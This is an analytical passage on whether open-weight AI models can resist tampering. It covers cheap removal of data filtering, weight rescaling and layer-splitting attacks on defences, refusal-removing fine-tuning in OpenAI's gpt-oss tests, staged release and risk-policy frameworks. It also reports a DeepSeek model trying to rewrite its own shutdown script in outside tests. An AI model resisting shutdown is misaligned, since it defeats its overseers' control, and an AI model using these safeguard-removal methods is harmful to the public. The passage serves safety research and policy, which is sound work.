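The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks controlling the training data as one of the two most important techniques for open models. It also concludes that no current method can guarantee safety.

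Researchers have proved guarantees against unknown attacks for a narrower problem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied image classifiers that add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy and report the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer appears with probability p, which is more than one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

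R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the reported answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, an attacker within the limit could change one number by almost 0.5, or all 150,528 numbers in a typical small colour picture by about 0.0013 each. The guarantee covers every attack within this limit, including those nobody has invented yet, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the change. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as sticking a label over half the picture.

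A person who holds the weights can easily escape this kind of guarantee by running the classifier without the noise and the vote. A developer might instead try to prove that a model stays safe after any sufficiently small change to its weights, but the attacker could make a larger change. Some setting of the weights would give an equally capable model with no safeguards, and the attacker's only obstacle is the work needed to find it.

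The attacker can always ignore the published weights and train a new model, so for any protection

cost of removing it ≤ cost of training an equivalent model without it

Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3.14 × 10²² calculations to train, which would cost about $100,000 at the chip price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. They estimate that undoing the filter costs under $100, less than a thousandth as much. The training cost is an upper limit on what an attacker would need to spend, and it falls over time as chips and training methods improve. If another developer publishes an equally capable model without the filter, the limit falls to the cost of downloading it.

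A good protection also needs a proof that any successful attack requires at least a certain amount of resources. Recent theory mostly shows why such a proof is hard to find.

#### Missing information and fast learning

A model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a tiny example. A model multiplies its input x, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight a. The right answer is always x. If a is 0 at release, the model always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. Its loss is ½(a − 1)², so the gradient at a = 0 is −1, and one training step of size 1 sets a to 1, which makes the model always right.

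The model learned so quickly because its input already contained what it needed. A large language model can have a similar advantage, since general pretraining teaches it concepts that make it easier to learn a subject missing from its training data.

Learning speed can also change while a model's outputs stay the same. Suppose a model's output is a × b, where a and b are its weights. A small training step changes the output by an amount proportional to a² + b². The output is 1 whether both weights are 1 or a is 4 and b is 1/4, but the sum is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the same step has about eight times the effect. Language models have pairs of weight matrices that anyone can rescale in a similar way, without extra data or training.

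Rosati and colleagues applied this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, then briefly trained each version on hazardous biology questions. They tested the models on 100 other questions:

| Model | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 54.0% |

Rescaling closed more than half the gap between the original models, and slowing down the unfiltered model reversed their ranking. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once rescaling is taken into account.

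This goes further than their evidence supports. They did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, which might have restored the gap. They also trained on the benchmark's own questions, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers. Practice questions can teach a model how to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, about the same as the filtered model scored after training. The experiment does show that a developer shouldn't treat the number of training steps in one test as a lower limit.

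An earlier test had also found less resistance than the original study. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how many retraining steps models needed to reach 60% on the same benchmark. In the fastest setting, the strictly filtered model needed about 126 steps, while nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B with other defences needed between 20 and 66. Filtering was still the most durable defence, but by a factor of about two instead of more than ten. The comparison is rough because the models had different origins.

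#### Making training slow

Some researchers try to design models that are slow to retrain. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses the condition number κ, which is the steepest curvature of the loss divided by the shallowest. In simple problems, each training step reduces the remaining error to at most 1 − 1/κ of what it was. After 100 steps, almost no error can remain if κ is 10, but up to 99% can remain if κ is 10,000.

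But the formula only limits how slow training can be. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) points out that training may be much faster. For example, if the weights happen to start in the right place along the shallow direction, training only has to correct the steep one, which can take very few steps.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a stronger version called SpecDef. It makes certain weight matrices stretch their inputs much further and adds other matrices that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay almost the same, but ordinary training becomes unstable. On Llama 3.1 8B, when the stretching was increased enough, every attempt to restore removed biology knowledge damaged the model instead.

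The same researchers then proved that an informed attacker can undo this by splitting each layer into k layers, which can reduce the largest stretch from M to M^(1/k). If M is 10,000, splitting each layer into 4 reduces the stretch to 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker has to split each layer into 8 to get back to 10. The attacker can therefore offset a 10,000-fold increase in the stretch by making the model about twice as big as before.

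They argue that this weakness affects a broad class of methods that work by slowing down training. Their theory also leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or copy another model's abilities. Even if someone proved a lower limit under these conditions, it would not apply to the best-funded attackers.

### Preparing for an unpublished attack

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. In the 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. Around 1990, researchers outside the project published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses patterns in the results to work out the key. DES resisted this attack surprisingly well.

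Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose parts of the cipher to withstand it. They kept it secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency, because it could have broken other ciphers.

The designers had not prepared in the same way for linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (1993). The attacker looks for simple relationships between the bits of a message, its encrypted form and the key. The useful relationships hold slightly more or less than half the time. By 1994, Matsui had found a DES key using 2⁴³ known messages. The best differential attack needed 2⁴⁷, or 16 times as many, and the attacker had to choose them.

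Developers of open-weight models can prepare for unpublished attacks in the same way, if their own researchers or AI agents discover some before release. With DES, this preparation worked for many years against one attack class but gave less protection against another. The cipher also had a large margin of safety. Linear cryptanalysis needed about 70 terabytes of known messages encrypted with the same key, so few attackers could use it. Safeguards that cost less than $100 to remove have no comparable margin.

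The security of DES also had an upper limit that its designers knew from the start, because an attacker could try all 2⁵⁶ keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key this way in 56 hours. Organisations could encrypt new messages with a stronger cipher, but anyone who had recorded their old messages could still decrypt them.

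## How should a release decision allow for unknown attacks?

A developer that can't predict which attack will defeat a model's refusals can assume that one will, and assess what the model could do afterwards. Refusal-direction ablation, prefilling and harmful fine-tuning work differently, but each leaves the attacker with a model that answers most harmful requests. If the model would be safe enough to publish in that state, a new way of removing refusals adds little risk. A model that would be too dangerous without its refusals isn't safe to release, even if many attacks on it have failed.

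### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI used this approach for the larger gpt-oss model in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and applied OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods to a nearly finished version of the model.

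The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This version gives an estimate of what someone could get from any attack that only removes refusals, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They then trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a more ambitious attacker might.

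For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while it worked on difficult questions. They tested it on long written answers about biological threats, unwritten laboratory know-how, errors in experimental procedures and experiments that had gone wrong. On the written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. On finding errors in procedures, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts' 54%, despite extra training on that skill. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser.

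The main comparison was with o3, a model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted service and had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on the other three tests. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

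For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition challenges and tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped only 4% of the time.

The researchers also tried other ways to raise the hacking score, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but making that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

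### How much the test could show

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for improvements it could make within 14 working days. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR counts eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model was roughly level with o3 in biology, but they can't tell how far either model was from the threshold.

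METR also points out that an attacker could be richer than the one OpenAI imagined. The test did not cover a biology company doing major retraining and publishing the result, which other people could then build on.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also did not fine-tune the other developers' open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, and therefore how much danger its release added. It doesn't help establish how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

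### The gap between a refusing model and a compliant one

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers a simpler measurement that other developers can run themselves. It combines two results:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of harmful questions that the model answers, and accuracy is its score on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science. The safety gap is how much the product of these two numbers changes when someone removes the safeguards.

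Researchers compared Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful questions, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of the questions before an attack and 95% afterwards. The attack raises the smallest model's effective capability from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. A developer who tested the models only before the attack would see almost no difference between them and miss most of the danger from the larger one. In Qwen 2.5 models, the gap between effective capability before and after an attack also widened with model size.

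The product is a rough measure. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still have an effective capability of about 0.25. A model may also do worse on real harmful tasks than on harmless questions. But the measure might be too low for a determined attacker, who could train the model in dangerous skills, as OpenAI did, whereas the toolkit only removes refusals.

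The removal method also affects the result. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of trivia answers by 10 to 30 points, while ablation had little effect. Multiple-choice scores did not show this damage, so a developer who used only fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions could miss how much more useful an ablated model would be.

### What developers have done since

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), the AI company Thinking Machines describes how it tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that the models offered no more help than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

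The announcement gives no scores. It describes training the models to comply but not training them to get better at dangerous tasks. A month later, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* listed the maximum risk a model can pose after release as an open research question. The company wants to know how that risk depends on an attacker's time, data and effort.

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, the company will test every model it plans to publish without the guardrails that protect its hosted service. It then assigns the model a level in each area of risk:

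| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Further risk analysis, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Committee approval and a documented safety buffer below DeepSeek's limit for unacceptable risk |

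ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approval for the hosted service will not count as approval for publishing the weights. The distinction matters because, in an outside evaluation cited in the article, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the hosted service's guardrails, compared with 12% with them.

Switching off a service's filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so DeepSeek's tests will be weaker than OpenAI's unless DeepSeek also removes the refusals.

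### Why a worst-case estimate ages

The weights of a published model stay the same, but people keep finding better ways to use them. They write new software that lets a model plan, use tools and divide tasks, and they develop better training methods. A score from the day of release can therefore become too low for what the model can now do, even if the original test was excellent.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed improvements of this kind and converted each into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The compute figures come mainly from ordinary benchmarks, so they may not apply to weapons or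 hacking.

The gpt-oss study measured improvements made before release, with mixed results. Browsing clearly helped in biology. In hacking, extra training and repeated sampling achieved little, which suggests that OpenAI had nearly exhausted the methods it tried. But the model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Later software might correct these faults, and Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which more elaborate software improved performance. No published study seems to have repeated their tests on gpt-oss with newer tools, so it is not known how far the model's worst-case scores have risen since 2025.

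A developer can allow for unknown attacks by leaving a margin between a model's test score and the score it considers unacceptable. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 48 on a test of dangerous ability, and the developer's limit is 60. If better tools add 5 points a year, the score will be 58 after two years, which is still below the limit. But if that estimate could be wrong by 6 points in either direction, the true score could be anywhere from 52 to 64, so it might exceed the limit.

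To stay below the limit even in the bad case, the model has to satisfy

s + g·t + e < L

where s is the score at release, g is the yearly gain, t is the number of years, e is the possible error and L is the limit. With these invented numbers, s has to be below 60 − 10 − 6, or 44. A model that starts at 48 could reach the limit after only 1.2 years.

The yearly gain is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and progress may come in jumps, for example when someone invents a new training method. The number of years is also hard to estimate, because copies of the model stay usable indefinitely. The developer has to guess when newer models or better defences will make the old model unimportant.

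### What official guidance asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out its full capabilities, and for attackers who get around its safeguards.

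*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code also recognises how hard open-weight models are to monitor after release, and so encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the EU rules if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or risks. A company that retrains a model can therefore have duties of its own, but the rule is unlikely to deter criminals from modifying one.

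The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, also recommends a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates at release and the risk it will tolerate. Neither text sets the size of the margin.

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. It also recommends that developers judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after fine-tuning.

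The framework also considers how well society could withstand the harm. A model that can find software flaws, for instance, is less dangerous where organisations repair their systems quickly. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. This is sensible, but it makes the limit harder to check, because the framework relies on an overall judgement rather than defining a test for each factor.

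Based on that judgement, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, so hosting platforms, businesses and other defenders have to respond.

### Releasing a model in stages

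In their framework, Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in 2026, as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account relies on Z.AI's own statement, and the company helped write the framework. Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed the model as a result.

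Thinking Machines proposes a similar staged path. Early access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers retrain the model while the company can still monitor them and close their accounts. Vetted researchers can study the weights directly, and monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model.

Stages like these can reveal prompt attacks that the developer's testers missed, and hosted fine-tuning can reveal some retraining attacks. The developer can then change the model before anyone has a permanent copy. But a capable attacker who expects the weights to become public has good reason to wait, since any attack they try on the hosted version could help the developer fix the model.

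A staged release could miss an attack like ablation, which researchers described nine months after Meta released Llama 2. They needed access to models' activations to find it, so users of a hosted service could not have discovered it. If Meta had offered Llama 2 only as a hosted service for the first six months, it would still have released the weights before anyone described the attack. Giving selected researchers full access would have improved the chances of finding it, but far fewer people would have had that access than later downloaded the model.

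Staging can also give defenders time to prepare for what the model can do, whichever attack removes its safeguards. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that this head start is useful only if defenders have protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release. In Commey's model, defenders finish their work at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the private stage lasts τ years. The chance that defenders finish first is then

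μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey uses 0.95 as an illustrative value for λ, so attackers need about a year on average. If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2. A six-month stage then succeeds 52% of the time, and a one-year stage 64%. Even a stage of unlimited length would succeed only 68% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. In this example, helping defenders work faster can achieve more than extending a stage that is already long.

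### Does an old model matter once newer ones exist?

Worst-case tests and safety margins may seem excessive for a model that will soon be out of date. Someone who wants help with a crime will normally choose the most capable model available, so a new attack on an old model may give them nothing they lack. On this view, what matters is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm possible with this model − harm possible with the best alternative

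Current figures support this argument for many old models. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. Anyone can therefore download models far more capable than Llama 2, and fine-tuning can usually remove their refusals too. A better attack on Llama 2 would be of almost no extra use to a misuser who has the hardware to run a newer model.

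The argument doesn't apply to products that still run an old model, because an attacker has to break whichever model the product uses. There are few figures on how many products do this, and download counts are the nearest substitute. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. So new models spread fast, but the other five were older or of a different kind. Download counts also reflect use only loosely, because one business may download a model repeatedly while another runs a single copy for years.

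Old models could also become more important if protections improve. For example, if developers learn to filter weapons research out of new models without making them less useful, a misuser might prefer an older, less capable model that still has the knowledge. The best alternative for a misuser therefore depends on the task and may not be the newest model.

#### A baseline that keeps moving

Marginal risk is also a poor guide if developers compare each model only with the last one. If every release is 3 points more dangerous than the best existing model, ten releases add 30 points, although each increase looks small. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to consider absolute risk as well. DeepSeek's L1 level has the same weakness, because its upper boundary rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model.

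Zhang notes that marginal risk is hard to interpret unless evaluators agree on a baseline for comparison. A hosted model may be as capable as an open one, but its operator can block requests and close accounts. Treating the two as equal alternatives assumes that malicious users can easily get past those controls.

Hosted models have also become more dangerous since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In 2025, OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below "High". In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. If open-weight models continue to trail hosted ones by three to seven months, they could match the GPT-5.6 models between October 2026 and February 2027. A developer could then show that its new model was no more capable than existing hosted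 models and still release one that OpenAI would consider to need special safeguards.

### Openness and the most capable models

Holding back a model also means losing the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues list several. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, hospitals and other organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and people can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling who can use the technology.

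Releasing weights can also improve safety directly. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights. Without them, the public might never have learned about ablation or the defences against it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report, adds that security teams can adapt open models to detect attacks without sending confidential data to another company.

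Withholding a model could also hurt defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Commey models the increase in a group's expected access t years after release as e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, release adds 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance of having such a model after one year and 50 points to the defenders'.

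But casual misusers may have almost no other way to get an equivalent model. Their λ is close to zero, so release adds nearly 100 points. The rates in Commey's model are assumptions, and changing them changes the best policy. The calculation is still useful because it separates people restrictions would barely delay from people they might stop altogether.

The case for restriction is strongest for models that would set a new level of dangerous capability. No equally capable open model exists to limit the marginal risk, and tests are least able to provide reassurance. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because that model was hosted, Anthropic could at least monitor it and change its safeguards.

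Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. If it had published the weights instead, attackers would have received the same ability on the same day as defenders.

A developer can't take back weights once they are published, which favours waiting when the worst-case estimate is close to the limit or very uncertain. For a model well below the level of models already available, waiting would mostly deprive people of its benefits.

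One developer's caution also has limited effect if others don't share it. Özcan and colleagues note that a company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose common standards that tie the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. Without such standards, a competitor may publish an equivalent of a withheld leading model within a few months, and the benefit of withholding it depends on how much defenders can repair in that time.
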